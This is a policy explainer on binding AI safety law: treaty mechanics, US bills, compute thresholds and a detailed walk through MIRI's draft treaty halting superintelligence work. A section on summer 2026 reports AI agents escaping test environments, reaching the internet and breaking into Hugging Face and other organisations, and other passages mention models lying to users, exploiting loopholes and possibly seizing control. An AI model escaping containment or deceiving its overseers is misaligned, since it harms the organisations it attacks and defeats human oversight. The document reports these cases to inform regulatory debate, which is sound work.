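# Legal routes to binding AI safety: international treaties and proof of safety before scaling or deployment

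## What makes an AI safety rule binding

Governments could bind the developers of the most capable AI systems by treaty or by statute. A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, and it could limit or halt certain AI work everywhere. A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and it could require developers subject to it to show that a model is safe before they build or release it. As of early December 2026, no treaty limits how capable an AI system may become. The United States also has no single comprehensive federal law on AI, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), although legislators in 46 states had introduced more than 1,800 AI bills by July.

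Most of those bills deal with other matters. The relevant proposals concern frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) and superintelligence (AI that would far exceed human ability across most cognitive tasks).

### Duties, enforcers and penalties

A rule binds a company when the law sets a duty, a regulator or court has authority to enforce it, and a breach carries a penalty. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026, would meet all three conditions, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would forbid the development of superintelligent systems and create a federal agency to enforce the ban. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a court could force a company to dissolve, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

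A voluntary commitment is a published promise that no court or regulator can enforce as law. Twenty leading AI companies signed one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. There is some doubt about how well they kept it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an outside tracker that gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. Such promises are often weakly worded too. Under the White House's accord with six AI firms, each company "will aim to" have a board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord "nonbinding".

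Some government pressure fits neither description. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, ruled out mandatory licensing of new models. Yet that month the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and by July it was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that the administration had not published its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Companies may well obey such a system as carefully as they would a statute, but outsiders cannot check whether the government applies it evenly, and a president can drop it without asking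 Congress.

### How a treaty becomes law

The title of an international document does not determine whether it is legally binding. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* gives four tests: the parties must intend to create legal rights and duties, they must be states or international organisations with the power to make treaties, international law must govern the agreement, and it must be in writing. Governments often call a document a "declaration" to state aspirations without creating obligations, as they did at Rio in 1992. But the 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong between Britain and China is a binding treaty.

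Negotiators settle a treaty's text and formally adopt it, and then states sign it. Where a treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet commit a state to the treaty's terms, according to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. It obliges the state only to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state consents to be bound later, when it ratifies the treaty. Even then, the treaty has no legal force until it enters into force, which for a treaty with many parties usually requires an agreed number of ratifications. For example, states concluded the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main rulebook on treaties, in 1969, but it did not enter into force until January 1980.

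In the United States, the Constitution lets the president make treaties "provided two thirds of the Senators present concur" (U.S. Senate, *Advice and Consent*). Senators vote on a resolution that empowers the president to ratify the treaty, not on the treaty itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties*. The Senate therefore cannot bind the country if the president declines to ratify. If all 100 senators attend, two thirds means 67. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the November 2026 midterms gave the Democrats 56 seats, so an AI treaty with every Democrat behind it would still need 11 Republicans.

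A president can avoid that vote by concluding an executive agreement, which doesn't need the Senate's two-thirds consent, or by seeking approval from both chambers through the ordinary legislative process. Domestic law is still the last step, because many treaties and executive agreements contain provisions that American courts cannot enforce until Congress passes implementing legislation, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* explains. A treaty that capped the size of training runs would bind the United States as a country. To bind a company in California, Congress would most likely have to write the cap into a statute, with penalties and an agency to enforce it.

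To become a statute, a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which a minority can use to keep it from coming to a vote. If the president vetoes the bill, Congress can override him only with 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Wiblin thinks a strong AI bill would struggle to get enough votes for an override at today's level of concern.

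### Where law can intervene in the making of a model

A frontier model begins as a very large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips work for weeks or months while the network predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly after each error. Much of the training that follows is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program strengthens the tendencies that earned a good score. Developers use "scaling" to mean training a more capable model with more computation, data or reinforcement learning.

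After training a model, the developer tests it and usually has its own staff use it (internal deployment) before releasing it to customers or the public (external deployment). The law can therefore impose requirements before a training run, before internal deployment or before external deployment, and the choice changes what a rule can achieve.

A rule that applies before training can stop a dangerous model from being built. But the regulator has no model to test yet, so it must judge by the size of the planned training run or by the developer's record with earlier models. The Sanders bill would apply at this stage, pausing the training of advanced systems until the new agency had its rules in place.

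The next point is before internal deployment, when there is a model to examine. Developers increasingly want to use their models for AI research, so a model that never reaches the public could still help build a more powerful one. Thieves could also steal it from the company's servers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House, would have government evaluators test models before internal or public deployment. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. By then the regulator can test something close to the finished product, but the developer has spent its money and will press hard to sell.

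### Compute thresholds

A law on frontier models must specify which models it covers, and most drafts do this by the size of the training run, measured as the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that computers perform during training. A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a legal duty or prohibition applies.

The best-known compute threshold is 10^26 FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion operations per second, would take just under four months to reach it. President Biden used this threshold in a 2023 executive order, and most of the state bills adopted it. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above it as of May 2026, with around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. These counts rely on estimates, since many developers do not publish the size of their training runs.

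Other drafts set the threshold much lower. The EU's heavier duties start at 10^25 FLOP, and so does the pause in the House version of the Sanders bill, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The model treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the treaty would prohibit a new run of that size.

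Compute thresholds are appealing because developers can calculate in advance whether a training run will cross them. But compute is a crude measure of danger, and it gets cruder over time as better algorithms and data let developers train more capable models with the same computation. When California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a frontier-model bill in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. Most drafts address these problems by allowing someone to revise the threshold.

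### What the rules are meant to prevent

Most proposals address one or more of three dangers. People could use a model to help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. A model could carry out cyberattacks, at someone's direction or with little human control. And developers could lose control of a system, so that it acts against their wishes and they cannot stop it. Recent American laws and bills call these catastrophic risks, which they typically define as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

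The drafts bring in superintelligence when they address loss of control, but they define it differently. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours a halt, mean an AI substantially smarter than humans at *all* cognitive tasks. According to a summary of the Sanders bill, an AI need only match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, which a system could do a good deal earlier.

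The argument that superintelligence could cause human extinction starts with how models are trained. Training produces weights, and nobody can tell from them why a model made a particular choice or how it will behave in an unfamiliar situation. So nobody can reliably give a model a chosen goal. Models are also getting better at long tasks, and Scher and colleagues cite documented cases of current models lying to users or exploiting loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. If developers continue until such a system outperforms people at everything, it might take control from humans to keep them from interfering, or destroy the conditions for human life as a side effect of pursuing something else. AI systems that do AI research could shorten the time available for corrections. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic,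 puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%.

Critics can dispute the argument at several steps. Present methods may stall well short of superintelligence. If progress is gradual, developers may find and fix faults in weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. Even a very intelligent system would need factories, money and human cooperation to do lasting harm, which gives people time to respond. Scher and colleagues themselves say that they offer general intuitions about the difficulty of the problem and do not fully defend the claim that developers will fail to solve it in time. Survey evidence is also inconclusive. In a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. That share is high for any technology, but most respondents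 put the chance lower, and all of them were guessing about systems that did not exist.

### The incidents of summer 2026

Until mid-2026, loss of control was mostly limited to theory and laboratory experiments. Then several developers disclosed that their AI agents, which carry out computer tasks on their own, had entered outside systems without permission.

In late July OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in a report the same month that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. OpenAI later acknowledged that its system had accessed four other publicly available services, according to MeriTalk.

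At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had reached the internet from test environments and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations, Anadolu Agency reported. Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave the model internet access.

Some of these cases are more worrying than others. By Meta's account, people left an opening that a stricter testing procedure might have prevented. The OpenAI case is harder to attribute to carelessness alone, because the models escaped an environment meant to contain them and, according to Common Dreams, it was Hugging Face that raised the alarm. Those models were still being tested, so a law that applied only from public release would have come too late.

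The incidents had a quick political effect. Sanders's office cited them as the reason for his bill. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. Trump answered that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

### From calls for licensing to the first state laws

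Binding rules were proposed before these incidents, and companies once asked for them. In 2023, OpenAI publicly advocated licences for powerful models. Over the following months, governments mostly obtained non-binding commitments. States signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit in November 2023, and the companies made their promises in Seoul six months later. The EU, however, adopted binding rules in its AI Act of 2024.

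California's legislature then tried to go further by passing S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after strong industry opposition. A year later he signed S.B. 53, a lighter law focused on disclosure. New York's governor signed the similar RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois approved a bill in 2026. According to CSIS, the most demanding proposals failed, while those that resembled what companies already did became law.

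Washington moved in the opposite direction for most of that time. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it, and that December Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge such laws in court. His administration wavered only in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, described a possible order requiring that future models be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". The order Trump signed in June made the review voluntary. By December, with the elections over, members of Congress had introduced three frontier-AI bills that would let the government block a dangerous model. Hashim and colleagues note that none would override stronger state laws.

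People who argue over these bills broadly hold one of four positions. Supporters of a halting treaty want the United States and China to lead all other countries in stopping work towards superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe. Those who want proof of safety first would forbid a developer to scale up or deploy a frontier model until a regulator accepted its case that the model was safe. Advocates of disclosure with limited stop powers would let development continue while developers published their safety plans, reported incidents and underwent audits. The government would intervene only against a model it could show to be dangerous. Opponents of binding limits would leave safety to companies' own commitments and existing law, because they expect new restrictions to slow American developers and help China.

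## The case for a treaty that halts work on superintelligence

The argument for a halting treaty has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers may build superintelligence soon.
2. Nobody knows a method that would keep it under control.
3. A country that holds back is still exposed to a superintelligence that someone builds elsewhere.
4. Therefore only an international prohibition is enough.

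### The argument step by step

The claim that superintelligence may be near is a forecast. Scher and colleagues support it by noting that, within five years, AI went from failing to hold a conversation to solving hard exam questions. They also cite independent experts whose median dates for AI that automates AI research range from 2028 to 2033. Such systems might then produce a substantially superhuman successor within months or a few years. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026). He was reacting to an Anthropic mathematician's unverified claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, with help from the company's Claude model. Technology executives have commercial reasons to be optimistic about AI, so Wang's opinion is weak evidence by itself.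 In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026), a critic of the treaty idea argues that no realistic understanding of the technology supports a sudden jump to runaway superintelligence.

The date when superintelligence arrives mainly affects how urgent a treaty is. If superintelligence were thirty years away, governments could try milder rules first and see how they worked.

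The case for a halt depends most on the claim that no one knows how to control a superintelligence. If developers had a reliable way to do so, governments would have good reason to regulate superintelligence but much less reason to stop everyone from building it. Supporters of a halt offer two main kinds of evidence that no such method exists. First, developers have not solved much easier problems, such as stopping users from crafting inputs that make current models produce what their developers try to prevent. Second, people understand little about how models work inside. In a June 2026 essay for the online magazine Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, who founded and runs the campaign group ControlAI, cites an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens in an AI model.

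This evidence is fairly strong on what researchers know now, but weaker on whether they will find a method in time. Some companies hope to speed up the search by having AI systems do alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals people intend). Scher and colleagues concede that this might work if the companies had a detailed plan and were far more careful than they are now. But they doubt that early systems could solve the problem quickly, and systems capable enough to do so might already be dangerous. Researchers would also need to trust the early systems, or at least be able to get useful work from them without trusting them.

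The case depends on who should bear the risk of being wrong. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, because governments impose strict precautions in fields such as nuclear power against risks hundreds of times less likely. The comparison is imperfect because engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves, whereas the 10% figure summarizes expert opinion about machines that nobody has built. The critic in Persuasion adds that stopping advanced AI is also dangerous, because it might help to prevent threats to humanity such as pandemics and asteroid strikes. A full comparison would have to estimate the risks of both halting and continuing.

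The third premise is easier to accept if the second is true, since the danger from a system that its own makers could not control would not stop at national borders. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer would likely catch up in a couple of years. Companies face the same problem. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same, according to the British peer Lord Hunt in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (2026).

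The conclusion also depends on ruling out alternatives to a prohibition, such as licensing developers or building advanced AI in a joint international project. Scher and colleagues argue that regulators and international bodies don't know how to align a superintelligence either. They also think better defences would not suffice, since some AI-enabled weapons may be much cheaper to use than to defend against. They are probably right that a licence issued without knowing how to align the system is worth little. But a regulator that truly required proof of safety would refuse licences until someone could supply it. If every relevant country had such a regulator, the result would be close to a halt. The word "only" in the conclusion is therefore too strong, unless one expects regulators to give way under pressure.

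### What the MIRI draft would prohibit

Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and Abeyta published their draft agreement through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025, and it appeared in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference in July 2026. They offer its fifteen articles as an illustration, and the numbers in it are best guesses. Governments would negotiate their own text and probably divide it among several treaties.

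Article I bars each party from developing or deploying superintelligence, and from permitting activities that materially advance towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so in practice the treaty relies mainly on its training limits. Under Article II, the parties will presume that anyone who exceeds those limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

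Article IV sets those limits. It bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and any further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. In mid-2025, Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models that had already passed 10^24 FLOP. Anyone can download many of these models, so governments cannot recall them, but governments could still stop developers from making large improvements to them.

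To train a model using between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors could obtain copies of the model during training, and the treaty's technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. That body could also make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even to the ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission.

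Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. They chose a training compute limit of 10^24 FLOP because they expected models below it to be safe with 2025 algorithms, with some margin for algorithmic improvement.

### Control of chips and research

Governments would struggle to enforce a limit on training if they didn't know where the chips were. Under Article V, parties would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, and put it in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Companies could keep ownership of their chips and use them remotely.

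The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. At a realistic rate of use, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. A hundred thousand H100s reach 10^24 in under three hours. But the 120-day deadline looks optimistic, because in an appendix Scher and colleagues schedule the registration of 100-chip clusters for day 100 and of 16-chip clusters for the second year.

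Article VI would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Concentrated production makes this more practical, since a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures around 90% of those chips. Countries outside the treaty would normally not be able to buy AI chips from its members, which gives them a reason to join. The two leading powers could also cap yearly production so that no country stockpiles chips and then leaves. Article VII would require continuous checks on how the chips are used, and operators would have to switch off any that inspectors could not verify.

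Restrictions on research are probably the hardest part of the draft to accept. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea", but include them because better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, after four years a training run at the legal limit of 10^24 FLOP could produce a model that would have needed about 8 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. Some advances bring larger gains. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the requirement roughly sevenfold. If the trend continued for long enough, home computers would be enough to train dangerous models, and the drafters don't think governments should monitor those computers even if they could.

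Article VIII therefore covers research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many small sites, more efficient AI chips and better methods of making them. The technical body would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to monitor. Parties could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

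Article IX would enforce this by requiring each country to set up an agency that can punish offenders. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and the treaty's research division might track where those researchers work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps a few hundred people are essential to frontier work. That is plausible for large projects, but they admit that a handful of researchers pursuing a different approach on ordinary hardware would be much harder to find.

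American courts might also object. The draft's main precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates the right to free speech. It might have done so after the government sued in 1979 to stop a magazine from explaining the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case.

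### Who would run the agreement

Article III would put the United States and China in charge as the first members of an Executive Council, which could admit others and would act only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work under a director-general, who could change a limit immediately if delay were dangerous. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Under Article XIII, the technical body could also test new models and use the results to adjust the limits.

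Article X would let a party that suspected a hidden data centre request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice. The host country would have 24 hours to open the site, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such visits a year. But every inspection needs the council's consensus, and the draft doesn't require a member to recuse itself when the site is in its own territory. Read literally, the draft would let China or the United States veto an inspection on its own soil. Each would then have to rely on its own intelligence agencies and on informants, whom the other parties would have to offer asylum. The same veto weakens Article XI, under which the council settles disputes and can call for sanctions.

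Smaller countries have a different reason to worry, because Article XIV lets the council amend the treaty by its own consensus while everyone else can only recommend changes. If France or India joined, the United States and China could write future rules for its AI industry without its consent. Scher and colleagues expect that the two powers could attract nearly every state with security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and could put economic pressure on the rest.

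### Enforcement and withdrawal

Article XII sets out how parties could respond to anyone who tries to build superintelligence anyway. Except in emergencies, a party would begin with measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, it could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize chips or destroy a data centre by military force. It could do this on its own judgement if it had credible evidence, and the council would review the action afterwards. The attacker could not annex territory or try to change the government, and would have to stop once the threat was over. Other parties would promise not to retaliate.

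These powers extend to countries that never joined the treaty, which is legally doubtful because those countries never consented to them. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that right applies if "an armed attack occurs", and many international lawyers reject strikes on a threat that is still years away. Scher and colleagues answer that states already act this way, as Israel and the United States did when they bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They prefer to state the threat of force openly because doing so deters better and a written rule can limit how force is used.

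The agreement has no end date. Under Article XV a country may leave after 12 months' notice, but during that year it must give up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. It remains open to attack afterwards if it starts work on superintelligence. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions, and these terms are meant to make that kind of exit much harder.

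The restrictions could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them when, among other things, alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and broadly agree that their methods work. A single project under global monitoring might then proceed. The last of their six proposed stages is to build superintelligence safely, so they are proposing a long delay, not a permanent ban.

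The path begins with much smaller steps. The United States and China would promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals, and would start tracking chips. Next they would open secure channels between officials and notify each other of large training runs. They would wait until later to negotiate limits, test ways of checking them and conclude the full agreement. The fifth stage is for the research that would make the sixth possible. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) was written when there was little political will for such a treaty, but it argues that this is often true of a policy until a crisis or public pressure suddenly changes it. That can happen, but the argument doesn't show when it would happen or whether governments would then choose this policy.

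### How the drafts differ

MIRI's version is the third of three similar texts. The first was Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The second, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

| | Miotti, 2023 | If Anyone Builds It, 2025 | Scher and colleagues, 2025 |
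|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on new training runs above | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Oversight from | 10^21 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Existing models above the ban | No possession or use | Use under monitoring | Use under monitoring |
| Limits on research | None | Any improvement in frontier methods; all research on alternatives to machine learning | Work that materially advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification |
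| Who decides | An agency that states would negotiate later | A 15-seat council, mostly by majority | The United States and China, by consensus |
| Approval of medium-sized runs | Developers show that they follow national safeguards | Automatic after 30 days of silence, unless the agency takes longer | Written consent from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Notice before leaving | 6 months | 12 months | 12 months |

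The two 2025 drafts differ mainly in who holds power. The book's version has a council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries, and a majority could send inspectors into China over its objections. This would strengthen inspections, but neither great power is likely to sign such a treaty. Scher and colleagues made the opposite choice, and their narrower research ban should also be easier for countries to accept.

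Miotti's 2023 treaty is simpler, but harsher in that it prohibits the use of any system above the cap, including existing ones, so today it would outlaw most leading chatbots. It also forbids human-level AI, which it defines so loosely that people could argue about whether some current models qualify. It would take effect after only two countries ratified it, and it has no rules on military force. States would have to maintain and test emergency plans for halting a dangerous training run.

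Miotti's recent proposals are narrower. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (2026), he wants to prohibit superintelligence while allowing other AI development for defence and economic competition. He rejects the "pacing" that company leaders called for in the month it was published, because he thinks slower progress towards superintelligence would not remove the danger. Countries would begin with bilateral agreements. In his June essay for Persuasion, he proposes policing the ban through the chip supply chain and satellite images of data centres, and using export controls and sanctions against countries that don't join. That essay gives no compute threshold.

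A ban on superintelligence alone is easier to defend in public, but someone still has to recognise a forbidden project before it succeeds. A compute limit provides a way to do this, but it also stops some harmless models.

Some legislators have taken up the idea. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the United States and Britain. The British bill, from the MP Alex Sobel, would ban superintelligence at home and require the government to seek an international ban. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

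### Weaker treaties

Governments could instead agree on red lines, meaning particular uses or behaviours of AI that no state may permit. They might ban AI control of nuclear weapons or the use of AI to design a deadly virus. Even the critic in Persuasion would like a clear international statement against using AI to design such a virus. The protocol on blinding laser weapons is a precedent, since it bans their use and transfer but not their testing. Red lines would impose little burden and leave most AI research alone.

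Red-lines treaties are best suited to things that governments do on purpose. A state can promise not to attack a power grid, but it can't promise that a model it doesn't know how to control won't attack one. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a rule against unauthorised cyberattacks would have given prosecutors or diplomats something to cite, but it would not have kept the agents in their test environment. A red-lines treaty would have to regulate how developers train and contain models to do that, and it would soon resemble the heavier designs.

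Another option is an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported in 2023. Countries could continue to develop advanced AI if they declared their facilities and let inspectors in. Inspection is possible on a large scale, since the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 surveillance cameras. The IAEA also began work more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so an AI agency could start before countries agreed on what to forbid.

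Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, which helps them tell reactor fuel from bomb material, but AI inspectors have no equivalent way to tell a safe training run from a dangerous one in advance. They could count chips and computation, but the parties would still have to decide how much to allow. The nuclear system has also had failures. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired weapons outside the treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it. Four failures in over fifty years is a respectable record for nuclear weapons, but people who think that one uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone would need an AI treaty to do far better.

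A conditional treaty would set limits now but apply them only after a danger sign, such as a model that could automate most AI research. Sceptics might sign it, since they would give up little unless they turned out to be wrong. *If Anyone Builds It* recognises that governments may prefer to keep the option of stopping later, but advises against it. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) also advises against waiting for another "warning shot".

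Scher and colleagues give several reasons not to wait for a sign of danger. Nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, so the sign might come too late. Once a dangerous model exists, governments must control how people run it as well as how developers train new ones, which requires more intrusive checks. While governments waited, chips would also spread and states might build secret facilities.

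These are good objections to a treaty that does nothing until an emergency is declared, but they are weaker against one that registers chips and trains inspectors from the first day and delays only the ban on training. Such a treaty would let developers keep training models for the time being while preserving the ability to stop them quickly. Its members would still have to agree in advance on who declares the emergency. The July attack shows how difficult that could be, because one government might have called it a loss of control and another a badly run test.

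### The costs that the drafters accept

Scher and colleagues are fairly open about the drawbacks of their agreement. The world would give up useful AI, and the United States its technological lead. Companies and financial markets would lose money. Foreign inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets, and governments could abuse their power over data centres and researchers.

They accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence would be worse on nearly every count. On abuse of power, for example, they argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They find inspections and export controls under several governments tolerable by comparison, and think narrow legal powers and transparency could reduce the danger further. But this argument assumes that superintelligence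 would otherwise arrive. If it is still far off, governments would gain new powers over researchers immediately to prevent a concentration of power that may never happen.

Scher and colleagues also made compromises that weaken the halt. If all AI chips were destroyed, a country that broke the agreement would need perhaps a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. They would keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and trust inspectors to detect cheating. They concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want a longer one in case alignment proves harder than expected.

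The biggest uncertainty is whether the draft would still work. It says its terms would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them immediately, and warns that delay could undermine them. In August 2025, the draft treated letting existing models keep running as reasonable because they did not obviously seem able to do much to advance superintelligence. As of December 2026, existing models include Anthropic's Mythos and the models that attacked Hugging Face. A treaty that froze training today would leave far more capable systems in use than those the draft was written for, and its inspectors would have to monitor what those systems did as well as what developers trained.

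## The case for making developers prove safety first

Governments that don't want to halt AI development could instead require developers to show that it is safe. Under an approval regime, also called licensing, the law forbids an activity until a regulator accepts the developer's case that it is safe. People can support this if they think developers should show a powerful model is safe before exposing everyone else to it, even if they don't believe that superintelligence is near or that nobody will ever control it.

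### Who should bear the burden of proof

In the United States, a company can usually sell a new product without government approval, and regulators or injured customers must show that it is dangerous. Representative Greg Casar said that relying on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He exaggerated, since toasters and most software don't need approval. Supporters of licensing have to show that frontier models should be treated like the exceptions, such as medicines and reactors, which do.

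The burden of proof matters most when nobody has much evidence. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend development if a company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A rule like that lets a developer go ahead with a model that nobody understands, while an approval regime would require the developer to show that it is safe first.

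One reason to make developers prove safety first is that they know the most about their models. A developer's staff chose the training data, ran the tests and can examine the weights, while a regulator sees only what the company publishes or must by law hand over. If the government has to prove danger, the job falls to the side with less evidence, and a company may be better off not testing thoroughly. A lack of evidence would instead delay the company's product if it had to prove safety, which gives it a reason to pay for better tests.

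The developer also gains most from a release and would pay for only part of a disaster. Suppose that releasing a model now is worth $10 billion if the model is safe, and causes $1 trillion in damage if it is not. If *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, society comes out ahead on average only if, in billions of dollars,

(1 − *p*) × 10 > *p* × 1,000

This means a risk below about 1%. But a company worth $100 billion can't lose more than $100 billion, so if it collects the whole gain, it comes out ahead at any risk below about 9%. Between 1% and 9%, the company would want to release a model that society should want it to hold back. These figures are invented, but the gap appears whenever the possible damage exceeds what a company can pay. The threat of lawsuits doesn't close the gap, because a court can't collect more than the company has.

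Some of the harm would also be irreversible. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, or undo an epidemic. Regulators can learn from accidents when each one is small, but that approach works poorly when a single accident might kill millions.

The same arithmetic can justify release. If the model were worth $100 billion to society, for example because it sped up medical research, society could accept a risk of up to 9%. Officials may also be more cautious than the risks justify, since the public blames them for a disaster they approved but rarely hears about a useful product they refused. Critics of medicine and reactor licensing make this complaint. No developer can prove that a general-purpose model will never do harm, so "proof" has to mean a good argument that the risk is below some stated level. The case for shifting the burden of proof is therefore strongest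 for the few models whose worst plausible failure is a catastrophe, and weak for most other AI.

### Medicines, aircraft and reactors

Medicines pose much the same knowledge problem as AI. A patient can't tell a safe pill from a harmful one by looking at it, and the manufacturer holds most of the evidence. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded the next year by requiring manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

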